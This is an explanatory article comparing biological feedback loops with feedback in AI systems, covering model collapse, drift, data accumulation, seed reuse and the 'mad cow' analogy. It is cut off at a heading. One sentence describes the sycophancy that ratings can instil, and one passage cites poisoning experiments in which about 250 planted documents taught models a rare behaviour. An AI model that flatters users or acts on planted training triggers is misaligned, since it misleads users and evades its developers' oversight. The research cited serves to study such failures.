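# Feedback loops in living systems and in AI: do AI systems reinforce their own outputs?

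## What is a feedback loop, and where do AI systems have one?

In a feedback loop, a system's output becomes part of its later input. A boiler controlled by a thermostat, for example, warms a room, and the room's temperature then determines whether the boiler keeps running. Living bodies depend on such loops to regulate temperature, breathing and blood pressure.

AI systems have feedback loops too. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn partly from text that earlier language models wrote. Companies adjust them towards answers that people rate highly. In a long conversation, much of the text a model works from is its own. Writers who want to explain where this leads tend to borrow comparisons from biology, including inbreeding, mad cow disease, genetic drift, runaway sexual selection and homeostasis (the body's way of holding its internal conditions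 steady). The choice of comparison partly implies a forecast, because an inbreeding population loses variety over the generations, while a healthy body returns to roughly where it was. Checking the forecast takes a few terms from control theory, the engineering of self-regulating machines, and some idea of how a language model is made.

### Sign and set point

Negative feedback reduces a deviation and so tends to stabilise a system, while positive feedback enlarges a deviation. Despite the name, plenty of positive feedback is harmful. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, an essay on how physiologists came to understand self-regulation, tells the two apart by counting the links in the loop where more of one thing produces less of the next. An odd count means negative feedback. In the heated house, the link from a warmer room to less heating counts. The link from less heating to a cooler room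 doesn't, because both quantities fall together. The total is one, an odd number, so the feedback is negative and tends to stabilise the room's temperature.

The body regulates its temperature in the same way, but with more parts. Sensors in the skin, internal organs and brain detect temperature. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, combines their signals and triggers responses. *Mechanisms of Heat-Induced Sleep Disruption in Aging*, a review of temperature control and sleep, lists sweating and wider blood vessels in the skin when the body is hot, and shivering when it is cold. A loop's set point is the value it corrects toward, which for human core temperature is near 37 °C.

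Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, argues that the term "set point" misleads if it suggests a single target stored somewhere in the brain. Sweating and other responses each start at their own threshold, and the balance between them determines the temperature at which the body settles. Dehydration can shift that balance towards a higher temperature. A feedback loop can also stay active while correcting very little. In still, humid air, for example, a person may sweat heavily and barely cool because the sweat doesn't evaporate.

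Childbirth is the standard example of positive feedback. The hypothalamus releases the hormone oxytocin into the blood, and oxytocin makes the uterus contract. The contractions push the baby's head down and stretch the cervix, and nerves signal the stretching to the hypothalamus, which releases more oxytocin. *An empirical model for educational simulation of cervical dilation in first-stage labor* describes this sequence. The loop has no inverse links, and zero is an even number, so the feedback is positive and each contraction helps to bring on stronger ones.

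Measurements support the outline of this loop but not every detail. Uvnäs-Moberg, Ekström-Bergström and colleagues (2019), in *Maternal plasma levels of oxytocin during physiological childbirth*, reviewed 20 studies that took blood samples around normal labour. Oxytocin arrives in pulses, which become larger and more frequent until there are up to three every ten minutes, and its level rises as much as three- to fourfold at birth. Once the baby is born, the stretching that drove the loop stops. In one of the reviewed studies, oxytocin was back to about its pre-labour level half an hour later. But the pulses don't line up in time with individual contractions, so the textbook loop, in which each contraction triggers the next, can't be the whole mechanism.

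Better evidence for the mechanical part of the loop comes from an experiment that broke it. In *PIEZO channels link mechanical forces to uterine contractions in parturition*, Zhang, Kini and colleagues (2025) bred mice that lacked two force-sensing proteins in the rear half of the body. Most normal mice delivered their whole litter within two hours, while the altered mice took much longer and had weaker contractions. Most of the altered mice eventually developed stronger contractions, which suggests that other mechanisms can partly compensate for the missing proteins. A good way to test any supposed loop, including one in an AI system, is to break one link, leave the rest intact, and see whether the growth slows.

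### Gain and delay

How far a deviation grows or shrinks depends not just on the loop's sign but on its gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies the deviation. After *n* trips, a deviation of initial size *d* becomes *d* × *gⁿ*, where *g* is the gain. Small differences in *g* have large effects over many trips. At a gain of 1.1, a deviation grows to about 6.7 times its original size after 20 trips, while at 0.9 it shrinks to about 0.12 times its original size. Someone who measured only one trip would find a 10% change in either case and could easily mistake it for noise.

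That calculation assumes one disturbance at the start. In many loops, a new disturbance enters every round, for instance when each new version of a system adds the same small bias. Disturbances of one unit each add up to 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, and as long as *g* is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − *g*). With a gain of 0.9, a steady bias of one unit per round levels off at ten units. A loop can therefore multiply a bias tenfold and still be stable, so evidence that a bias grew doesn't establish that the loop is unstable.

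Negative feedback can also go wrong, usually because of delay. For example, when breathing slackens during sleep, carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, sensors detect it, and the sleeper breathes harder. But blood takes time to travel from the lungs to the sensors, so the harder breathing continues longer than needed. Carbon dioxide then falls too low, and breathing slackens again or stops. *Inherent vs. Induced Loop Gain Abnormalities in Obstructive Sleep Apnea* (Deacon-Diaz and Malhotra, 2018) explains that doctors quantify this by dividing the size of the breathing response by the size of the disturbance that caused it. This ratio is the product of how sharply the sensors drive breathing and how much a given amount of breathing changes the blood. The swings die out if the ratio is below 1, but if it is above 1, each correction overshoots by more than the last.

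The same article reports that one technique for measuring gain in people with sleep apnoea gave values between 0.33 and 0.42, while another gave values from 0.7 to 10.6. Gain also changes from moment to moment, and it is zero while a sleeper's airway is fully blocked because no response can get through. A figure for an AI system's gain likewise means little without the method and conditions that produced it, and a gain measured over a few rounds may not hold for the next twenty.

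### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them. Given some text, the program calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. It then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

The weights come from training, which has two main parts. In pretraining, developers take an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to make the token that came next more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes immense datasets from across the internet, which teams clean and filter before use, removing duplicates and some harmful material. After pretraining, a model continues text well but isn't yet a good assistant.

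The next stage is preference training, in which people compare or rate the model's answers and developers adjust the weights towards the kind of answer people prefer. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the ratings to train a separate reward model, which learns to predict what people would prefer and can then score far more answers than people could read. The word "feedback" in that name means a judgment of an answer. It becomes feedback in the engineering sense only when the judgments change the model and people then rate the changed model's answers. In practice the stages overlap, and developers continue to update models after release.

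None of this training normally happens during a chat. Physea Labs' *Does a model learn from my conversation while I use it?* explains that the weights stay frozen and that whatever a model picks up from examples in a prompt lasts only for that request. A user who spends an hour persuading a chatbot that it is wrong about chess hasn't retrained it. The user's arguments affect the next answer because they are in the text of the conversation, and a new conversation starts without them.

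A chatbot with a memory, however, can carry information from one chat into later ones. In 2024, Simon Willison described an early version of ChatGPT's memory as a fairly simple prompting trick, in which the software stored short notes about the user and added them, hidden from view, to the text of later chats. Since April 2025, the feature has also drawn on all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. OpenAI now also lists files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources, depending on the plan and region. Users can switch memory off.

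A conversation can also feed back more slowly, through training. According to OpenAI's help page *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on, though it excludes business and education customers by default. A conversation can then affect the weights when the company runs a new round of training on it and a vast number of others.

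### Four loops

An AI system's output can come back as input in four places. These loops differ in what returns and what it changes, and the fastest is many millions of times faster than the slowest.

| Loop | What returns | What it changes | Length of one round | Who closes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data loop | Text that a model wrote | The weights of a later model | Months to years | Developers who gather or generate training text, and people who post model output online |
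| Ratings loop | People's verdicts on a model's answers | The weights of the next version | Weeks to months | The company that collects the ratings and trains on them |
| Self-reading loop | A model's own words, or those of another copy | The text the model works from; the weights stay fixed | A fraction of a second per token, seconds to minutes per turn | The software that runs the conversation |
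| Person–chatbot loop | The chatbot's answers to the person, and the person's replies to the chatbot | The person's beliefs and habits, the conversation, any stored memory | Seconds to days | The person, by reading and writing back |

The training-data loop gets the most public attention. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, explain that model output ends up in public collections of text, which developers use to train later models, so errors or biases could compound with each generation. They add that training on large amounts of synthetic data, meaning data that a model produced, degrades the resulting models in some circumstances. In the extreme case, called model collapse, successive models lose diversity or accuracy. The loop's gain depends heavily on how much of each round's training data is recycled model output. Training text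 also contains human writing, and developers filter what they collect, though Kolt and colleagues note that AI-written text remains difficult to detect and remove.

At one round a year, this loop would not complete 20 rounds until the 2040s, which leaves plenty of time to notice a problem and change how the models are trained. But the slow pace also means that a flaw may spread widely, and enter other companies' training data, before anyone has measured it.

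In the ratings loop, judgements about the text return to the model, with or without the text itself, so the loop can push the model towards whatever raters like. If they prefer agreement to accuracy, it pushes the model towards sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of good judgement. Model output can also enter this loop indirectly. Kolt and colleagues point out that people hired to label training data sometimes give the work to an AI model, in which case one model's judgements shape another without any human preference involved.

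Every chatbot has the self-reading loop because it generates each token from the text so far, including its own. A person's questions usually interrupt the loop. But when two copies of a model talk to each other, or an AI agent spends hours alone working with its own notes, there may be very little outside input. Twenty rounds can pass in minutes. The model's weights don't change, so whatever builds up disappears when the session ends, unless someone saves the text or the software stores it in memory.

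In the loop between a person and a chatbot, both the person and the chatbot change. Older software had loops of this kind. Kolt and colleagues mention programs that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers act on the predictions, prices move, and the new prices go into the next predictions. Recommendation systems offer more of what a person has already chosen, which strengthens the taste the systems are responding to. With a chatbot, the person may also turn what they took from the conversation into an online post or a rating. The four loops can be described separately, but the same sentence can pass through several of them.

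### Random drift, selection and amplification

A phrase could become more common in each successive model because the AI is reinforcing its own outputs, but quite different processes could produce the same trend. A toy example helps to separate these explanations.

Suppose a model writes "sofa" half the time and "couch" half the time. It writes 100 sentences about furniture, a new model learns the proportions from those sentences, and this repeats for 20 rounds. The first batch might, by chance, use "sofa" 54 times. The next model then starts from 54%, and chance shifts the proportion again in its own batch. Nothing favours either word, and on average each model passes on exactly the proportion it received, which is a gain of 1. Yet after 20 rounds the proportion will typically have moved about 20 percentage points above or below half. This is random drift, change through chance in sampling,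 and geneticists call the same process in populations genetic drift.

If an editor between the rounds likes "sofa" and keeps sentences containing it at a rate 10% higher than the others, each round multiplies the odds of "sofa" by 1.1. After 20 rounds the odds are 6.7 to 1, a probability of about 87%. This is selection, which is change that happens because some outputs are kept or rewarded more than others. The editor could be a human rater, a quality filter, or the public deciding what to share.

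The model itself can also exaggerate a tendency, without an editor. Developers often set the software to favour likelier words, so a word with a slight lead in the training text can have a bigger lead in the output. If each round multiplies the distance from an even split by 1.1, a model that starts at 55% sofas reaches about 84% after 20 rounds. This growth of an existing tendency from one round to the next is called amplification. Selection is one possible cause of amplification, but here the cause is the copying step.

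Any of these processes could produce a single run that ends at around 80% "sofa", but repeating the experiment distinguishes them. Under random drift, runs with identical starts end differently, some with mostly "sofa" and others with mostly "couch". Under the editor's selection, "sofa" gains ground wherever it starts, rising to about 85% even from 45%. If the copying step exaggerates, the outcome depends on the starting point, and a model that starts at 45% falls to about 16%. Changing the sample size also helps distinguish them. With 10,000 sentences a round instead of 100, random drift over 20 rounds shrinks to about two percentage points, while the effects of the editor and the exaggerating model stay the same.

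Real loops can contain all of this at once, and some also contain negative feedback, so little accumulates. The public internet is even harder to interpret because it has run only once and nobody can restart it from 45%. Most of what researchers know about successive models therefore comes from small experiments in which they trained the whole chain themselves, often several times.

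## Is training a model on its own output like inheritance in a small population?

Suppose only one bird on a small island carries a particular gene variant, and it happens to leave no chicks. The variant disappears from the island, whether or not it was useful. This is genetic drift, the biological form of random drift. Luck matters most in small populations, where each generation is a small sample of the one before.

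The textbook model of drift is the Wright-Fisher process, named after the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. It assumes a population with a fixed number of gene copies, *n*. The next generation comes from *n* random draws among the present copies, with each copy going back into the pool after its draw. Some copies are drawn several times and others never. No variant has an advantage, so a variant that makes up 10% of one generation will, on average, make up 10% of the next, but in any single generation its share will be a little above or below that. If its share falls to zero, no later draw can bring it back. Given enough generations, one variant replaces all the others.

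The earlier loop in which a model chose between "sofa" and "couch" was a Wright-Fisher process with *n* = 100. Each sentence corresponds to a copy of a gene, and the two words correspond to variants of that gene.

### From gene copies to training samples

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) extends the comparison to everything a model knows. It treats knowledge as a list of items, such as facts, abilities or behaviors, each with a probability. A parent model produces *n* unfiltered samples, and a child model learns from them. In the simplest version, the child's probability for an item is that item's share of the samples. These are the steps of the Wright-Fisher process. The population is the set of training samples, so its size is *n*, regardless of how many models exist or how many people use them.

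Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves the same thing for word frequencies in the first half of Theorem 1. If a model gives a word probability *p* and writes a batch of *M* words, the chance that the word is missing from the batch is (1 − *p*)ᴹ. For *p* = 0.001 and *M* = 1,000, that is about 37%. In the other 63% of batches, the word appears 1.58 times on average, so the average across all batches is still one and the word's expected frequency hasn't changed. But a model that learned its word frequencies only from a batch without the word could never write it again.

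Overall diversity declines at a predictable rate. Geneticists measure it as the chance that two random draws differ, written *H*. If every draw gives the same item, *H* is 0, and with a thousand equally common items it is 0.999. Now take two draws from a child model. With probability 1/*n*, both trace back to the same training sample, so they must match. Otherwise they trace back to two separate samples, which differ with the parent's probability *H*. Each round therefore multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − 1/*n*, and after *t* rounds

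*Hₜ* = *H₀*(1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ.

With 200 samples a round, about 61% of the diversity remains after 100 rounds. With a million samples a round, it would take nearly 700,000 rounds to lose half.

However, rare items barely affect *H*. With 200 samples, one round removes only 0.5% of the diversity, but an item with a probability of 0.001 has an 82% chance of disappearing. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the time a chain of models takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original text. Words that occurred only once or twice are therefore at risk from the first round, long before anyone would notice a fall in overall diversity.

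Real collections of text aren't completely replaced each round. In Riis's theorem, new text can replace only a fraction α of the corpus, the body of text that models learn from. The variance that one round adds is then multiplied by α². Replacing a tenth of the corpus adds only a hundredth of the variance that replacing all of it would, and a word missing from the new batch survives in the nine tenths that stay.

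The other half of the theorem removes sampling noise by assuming an infinitely large corpus. It concerns *n*-gram models, an old and simple kind of language model that chooses each word by looking only at the previous few. Riis works out every set of word statistics that such a model would reproduce exactly, round after round. Each one is a mixture of endlessly repeating loops, such as "tick tock tick tock". With an alphabet of ten symbols and a memory of one symbol, there are more than a million basic loops to mix, and most mixtures don't look repetitive. In this model, then, the decay comes from finite sampling, because training on an infinite corpus does not inherently drive the output towards a single dull text.

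In a finite corpus, the run of words that leads into a distinctive phrase tends to disappear before the individual words do. The model then predicts the next word from a shorter run, and its prose becomes more generic. Riis demonstrates this over ten rounds with a model fitted to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. Modern language models don't work from counts of short word sequences, and Riis doesn't claim that they follow the same equations.

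### Real data as immigration

Isolated animal populations regain variety when migrants arrive, and fresh human data can do the same for a chain of models. Gilestro adds *m* verified real samples to the *n* inherited ones in every generation, and diversity settles at a steady level instead of falling to zero. When *m* is much smaller than *n*, that level is about 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of the real data's diversity. One real sample per generation keeps about two thirds of that diversity, and ten keep about 95%.

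The size of the training set doesn't appear in that formula. We can see why by tracing the ancestry of two samples backwards. In each earlier generation, the chance that both descend from the same sample is about 1/*n*, and this makes them identical. The chance that one of them is a fresh arrival from the real data is about 2*m*/*n*, and this makes them as different as any two real samples. The outcome depends on which event comes first, and the odds are 2*m* to 1 in favour of the arrival. A bigger training set makes both events rarer by the same factor, so the odds stay the same.

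The chain's final diversity therefore depends on the number of real samples, not their share of the training set. Ten real samples are about 5% of a training set of 200 and 0.0005% of a set of 2 million, but the chain ends up with about 95% of the diversity in either case. Conservation biologists similarly recommend, as a rule of thumb, one migrant per generation for small animal populations, whatever their size.

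Ten real documents per generation won't keep rare items in a language model, though. An item with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only a 0.1% chance of turning up among ten real samples. For an item with probability *p*, the chance of appearing in *m* samples is about 1 − e⁻ᵐᵖ, so even 10,000 real samples per generation would include the 1-in-10,000 item only 63% of the time, and a single copy can easily disappear again in the next round. The number of real samples needed depends on the rarest item the developers want to keep.

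The survival of rare items also depends on where the real samples come from. In one of Gilestro's simulations, 1,000 items fell into ten topics. When he took all the real samples from one topic, about half of that topic's rare items survived. When he spread the same number of samples over all ten topics, 7% did.

Gilestro finds some support for the count rule outside his own simulations, in experiments on data poisoning, where an attacker plants documents in a model's training data. About 250 planted documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models of very different sizes, although the largest had trained on about twenty times more text than the smallest. These experiments tested whether models acquire a behaviour, not whether they keep it, but they also found that the result was predicted by the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data.

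Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, reaches a similar conclusion more abstractly, proving that a closed chain eventually produces the same output forever. Any steady inflow of real data, however small, prevents this. The chain then fluctuates around the real distribution, but with more noise than real samples would have.

Other results do depend on the share of real data. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) study diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They assume that a fixed fraction α of each training set is real. In their analysis, the contribution of an old error shrinks by a factor of (1 − α)² with each generation. With 10% real data that factor is 0.81, so if every generation added the same amount of error, the total would level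 off at about five times that amount.

These findings are compatible with Gilestro's. If sampling noise is the only error, a larger training set dilutes the real data but also shrinks each round's error, and the two effects cancel. Real training also has errors that more samples don't reduce, and because these don't shrink to offset the dilution, the share of real data matters. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) isolates one such error, truncation, which comes from stopping the noise-removal process slightly early, and shows that truncation alone can push a chain progressively away from the real data.

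### How trained networks depart from pure drift

Gilestro also ran the loop on actual neural networks. One was a variational autoencoder, a type of image generator, which he trained on handwritten digits of thirty kinds (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), some of them rare. In each generation, he trained a fresh copy only on digits drawn by the previous network. Within fifteen generations, the thirty kinds had shrunk to one blurred shape. When he mixed in about 10% real digits each generation, all thirty kinds survived. He ran the experiment four times, using a separate network to count the kinds.

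This collapse was faster than random drift from sampling alone would cause, because the autoencoder gives its most common outputs even more probability than they had in the training data. Rare outputs therefore disappear sooner.

By contrast, Gilestro's sequence generators, which he trained on artificial data, spread some probability onto items they have never seen. This smoothing slows the collapse, but it also keeps spurious items in the distribution. Counting the surviving items therefore understates the damage, since a network can retain every item and still have the proportions badly wrong. For these networks, Gilestro instead measured how far the whole distribution had moved from the true one.

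He could reproduce each departure in his simulation by adding one adjustable number to the copying step. For smoothing he used a mutation rate, which occasionally introduces other items, and for sharpening a setting that exaggerates differences in probability. He concludes that a real learner behaves like the Wright-Fisher process plus a measurable bias. That fits his small networks well, but his language-model experiments are about merging several models into one, so they don't show how large the bias is in a chatbot.

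### Replacing data and accumulating it

The best-known experiment on this loop comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They scored each model by its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts real text. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34.

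The team then had the model write a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and continued for nine generations. The models trained on generated text did 20 to 28 points worse, though they still learned part of the task. More and more of their output was text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also produced a growing tail of strange text that the first model would never have produced. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

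Shumailov and colleagues called the process model collapse and divided it into early collapse, when a model loses rare material, and late collapse, when its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. They showed that if sampling is the only source of error and the loop stays closed, late collapse is certain to happen eventually. An item with a starting probability of *q* disappears with probability 1 − *q*, and otherwise takes over entirely. They noted that errors can also arise because a model cannot represent the real distribution, however much data it has, or because the training procedure introduces biases.

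The language experiment involved more than random drift. The models generated text by beam search, which searches for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so each round favoured text that was already likely. The prompts also came from the original articles every time, so some human text re-entered the loop even in the runs without any original training data.

The main reply to the paper was about a different assumption, that each generation's text replaces the last. On the internet, old text mostly stays where it is. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained chains of small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data were synthetic.) The error on unseen stories rose generation after generation when each model's stories replaced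 the previous training data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

Accumulating data also makes the dataset larger, which might have explained the difference. To test this, the team replaced the old data with increasing amounts of synthetic text. The error still rose, though more slowly, so keeping the original data did help.

Drift can be much smaller when each round's text is added to the pool instead of replacing it. If each round adds as much text as there was at the start, the new text makes up half of the pool in the first round, then a third, then a quarter. By Riis's α² rule, the first round adds 1/4 of the variance that a full replacement would, the second adds 1/9, the third 1/16, and so on. Those fractions add up to no more than about 0.65, however many rounds follow. In the "sofa" example, replacing 100 sentences a round typically moved the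 proportion by about 20 percentage points over 20 rounds. Adding 100 sentences a round to an original 100 would typically move it by only about 4 points, and running the loop forever would barely increase that.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove something similar for a simple linear model. Its error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's data replace the earlier data, but stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulate, even though the original data's share of the total shrinks toward zero.

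Accumulating data doesn't prevent all losses. When the team trained image generators on photographs of faces, the models trained on accumulated data still produced faces that differed in broad traits such as gender, but they no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. Their error also rose over the generations, although much more slowly than when new data replaced the old.

### What counts as model collapse

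Researchers can disagree about whether the same results show that a model has collapsed. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation study, so he had a stake in the dispute, but the examples of confusion are hard to argue with. In one of the experiments behind the "mad cow" comparison, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

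Schaeffer and colleagues also forecast which kinds of collapse are likely if real and synthetic data accumulate, datasets grow and their quality improves.

| What "collapse" can mean | Forecast by Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | No |
| Average error rises at all | No separate forecast |
| Average error grows without limit | No |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | Total loss is too slow to be a present threat |
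| Extra data no longer improves models as it used to | Possible, details unknown |
| Distinct kinds of real data vanish or blur together | Yes, to an unknown extent |
| Rare real data disappear | Yes, to an unknown extent |
| Models produce things that the real data never contained | No separate forecast |

The forecast of total loss of variety comes from the drift model, in which the expected time until only one item remains grows with the number of samples and the variety of the starting data. Public text contains roughly a quadrillion tokens, so Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. A fact that appears in only one or two documents could still disappear sooner.

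*Context Collapse* (2026) describes strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This result and the optimistic forecasts can both be true because they define collapse differently. The optimistic results concern whether error grows without limit from one generation to the next, while strong collapse concerns whether more data continues to reduce it. An error that stays at a small value therefore counts as collapse only under the strong definition. In Gilestro's formula, diversity similarly settles at a stable level that is always a little below that of the real data.

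Averages over many runs can also mislead. Suppose each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one. The curve narrows toward zero width, and its distance from the original, averaged over many runs, grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this growth comes from the curve's centre drifting at random, not from the narrowing. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by what is almost certain to happen in a single run, since developers care about the one chain of models they actually train.

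Definitions of model collapse still vary. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses the term for falling performance, while Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, use it for shrinking variety and a loss of quality in the way a model represents text. A report of collapse is therefore informative only if it includes the measure used.

### When the random numbers repeat

Drift in a large dataset should be slow, yet in some experiments models began repeating stock phrases within ten generations. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found a cause in the software that generates the text. The software in effect picks each token by drawing a random number for every candidate and combining it with the candidate's probability. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that lets a researcher repeat a run exactly. In vLLM, a program for running language models, setting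 one seed for a whole batch gives every text in the batch the same random numbers at each step. Reusing the seed for the next generation produces the same numbers again.

A phrase that the random draws happen to favour in the first generation then appears in many texts at once. Training on those texts makes the phrase more probable, and the next generation's draws favour it again. Liu and Han tested this explanation by changing only the seeds. For two StableLM models, they measured the fraction of four-word sequences that were distinct after three generations. This fraction had started at 0.98 or above in every chain.

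| Seeds | Same for the whole batch? | Reused each generation? | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed, reused | Yes | Yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| One seed, changed each generation | Yes | No | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| A seed per text, reused | No | Yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| A seed per text, changed each generation | No | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Sharing a seed and reusing it each generation caused the fast loss only in combination. Across seven models, the fraction fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 with both, but stayed at 0.98 or above with separate seeds. Changing the shared seed each generation helped only partly, because in two of three longer chains one phrase still spread to 15% or 30% of the texts by the eighth generation.

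Under random drift, a word that becomes more common by chance in one round is no more likely to do so in the next. Reusing a seed removes that independence, so the same phrase is consistently favored from round to round. After three generations, this bias was also in the model's weights. When Liu and Han gave one affected model a separate seed for each text, a phrase that had appeared in all of its output still appeared in 46% of it.

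It is unclear how many published results this affects. Liu and Han found the same seed pattern in the code for one published set of experiments. In one round of the released data, three quarters of the texts occurred 54 to 60 times each. They couldn't tell how much the pattern had influenced the findings. It can't explain the perplexity results of Shumailov and colleagues, because those came from beam search, which normally involves no random draws. Liu and Han's evidence comes from models with 1 to 4 billion weights, mostly with one run per condition.

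Separate seeds didn't make the loop harmless either. Five of the eight models still changed slowly, and the other three became incoherent within three generations. The diversity scores of those three stayed high because gibberish contains little repetition.

A repeat run can show whether this kind of slow change is random drift, as with "sofa" and "couch". In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026), Liu and Han trained eight models for five generations on a shared pool of one another's writing, with a separate seed for every text. None of the models started repeating itself, but their style changed, with common function words such as "the" and "of" falling from 211 to 78 per thousand words.

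A second run with different seeds changed in almost exactly the same way. On the researchers' scale of distance between texts, the models moved about 83 units from where they started, while the two runs finished less than one unit apart. Most of this change must therefore come from a bias that the models share, not from random drift. Filling a quarter or half of the pool with human writing slowed the change but hardly altered its direction. However, the scale averages over hundreds of texts, so it would not detect the loss of individual rare words, which is the damage that random drift causes.

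## Are "mad cow disease" and "inbreeding" accurate names for what happens?

One popular name for model collapse, "Model Autophagy Disorder" (MAD), refers to mad cow disease, which spread through British herds because their feed contained the remains of other cattle. Another, "Habsburg AI", refers to the Spanish Habsburgs, a royal dynasty whose members married relatives for generations, until the line died out in 1700. Both names imply that a closed loop ends badly. But the cattle and the Habsburgs were harmed in different ways, so the names suggest different problems in a model and different ways to prevent them.

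### The experiments behind "MAD"

The mad cow name comes from *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024), by Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, and "autophagy" means self-eating. In Rice University's *Breaking MAD*, Richard Baraniuk, whose team did the research, calls the name more apt than "model collapse".

The team trained chains of image generators in three kinds of loop. In some chains, each new model trained only on images from earlier models. In others, every model also trained on the same fixed set of real images. The remaining chains received new real images every round.

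The researchers used two measures to distinguish poor quality from lack of variety. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generator can roughly match. A generator that produces the same realistic face repeatedly has high precision and almost no recall.

People who generate images often give up some variety for quality by picking the best results or using a setting that keeps the generator close to its most typical output. "Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD" represents this preference with a number, λ. At λ = 1, the generator samples its full range, and lower values favour quality. In the simplest case, where the model is a bell curve, each round multiplies the expected variance by λ, so λ is the loop's gain for variety. At λ = 1 the expected variance doesn't shrink, but sampling error still eventually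 narrows any single chain of models.

The real networks deteriorated within a few generations. One chain began with 70,000 photographs of faces and another with 60,000 handwritten digits. When the networks were trained only on synthetic data with λ = 1, both precision and recall fell. Faint cross-hatching on the faces became more obvious each generation, and the digits were illegible by the tenth. When the researchers favoured quality, the images stayed realistic but variety disappeared faster. At λ = 0.8, the digit generator eventually drew essentially one version of each numeral, and its recall fell to zero.

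Random drift is too slow to explain most of this. The formula for expected diversity predicts that sampling 70,000 images per generation would remove less than 0.01% of the diversity in five generations. Most of the damage therefore probably came from the networks' imperfect copying. For example, Alemohammad and colleagues suspect that the generator's design produced the cross-hatching and the loop then amplified it.

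Adding the original photographs to every training set slowed the decline, and the team concluded that a fixed set of real data can only delay it. That conclusion now looks too pessimistic, because *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) describes loops of this kind in which performance levels off below the first model's. The paper also presents a training method that prevents the decline without any new real data.

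Fresh real data had a stronger effect. The chains settled at a level that depended on λ and on how much real and synthetic data they received each round, but not on the first model. In the bell-curve version, chains that started from 100 real samples ended up as accurate as those that started from 1,000. A modest amount of synthetic data improved the results because it carried over information from real data in earlier rounds. When the researchers favoured quality, however, too much synthetic data made the results worse than fresh real data alone.

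### How prions spread

Mad cow disease, or bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), involves a protein that healthy cattle already have. Marzola, Abuna and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy* that a misfolded copy of this protein, called a prion, acts as a template. Normal copies that touch it take on its abnormal shape and can then convert others. *The dynamics of prion spreading* calls this process autocatalytic, meaning that its product speeds up its own production. In control theory terms, this is positive feedback inside a single animal.

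Recycled feed also created a loop between animals. Processors turned carcasses into meat-and-bone meal, farmers fed it to cattle, and prions from infected animals reached healthy ones. The first British cases appeared in 1985, and the epidemic peaked in 1992 with 37,316 cases. It affected more than 280,000 cattle over two decades. Marzola and colleagues credit the decline largely to feed bans and the removal of high-risk tissues such as brain.

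The comparison between BSE and AI works for the feed loop, since in both a fault can spread when people feed a system's output back into it, and stopping this helps. But the MAD experiments contain nothing like the loop inside the animal. A chain of models can also lose variety by chance even if it starts with flawless data, whereas feed transmits BSE only if it contains prions.

Dilution also affects mad cow disease and model collapse differently. Because prions multiply, a small amount of contaminated feed can be enough to infect an animal, and healthy feed afterwards won't cure it. In the chains of models trained with fresh data, modest amounts of synthetic data often helped, and a poor first model made no lasting difference.

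Prion disease also comes from something toxic. Marzola and colleagues note that nerve cells don't degenerate merely because they lose the normal protein. In model collapse, much of the damage is missing information. An inspector can test feed for prions, but checking a training set one sentence at a time wouldn't reveal that a rare fact has disappeared from it.

### Subliminal learning is closer to a prion

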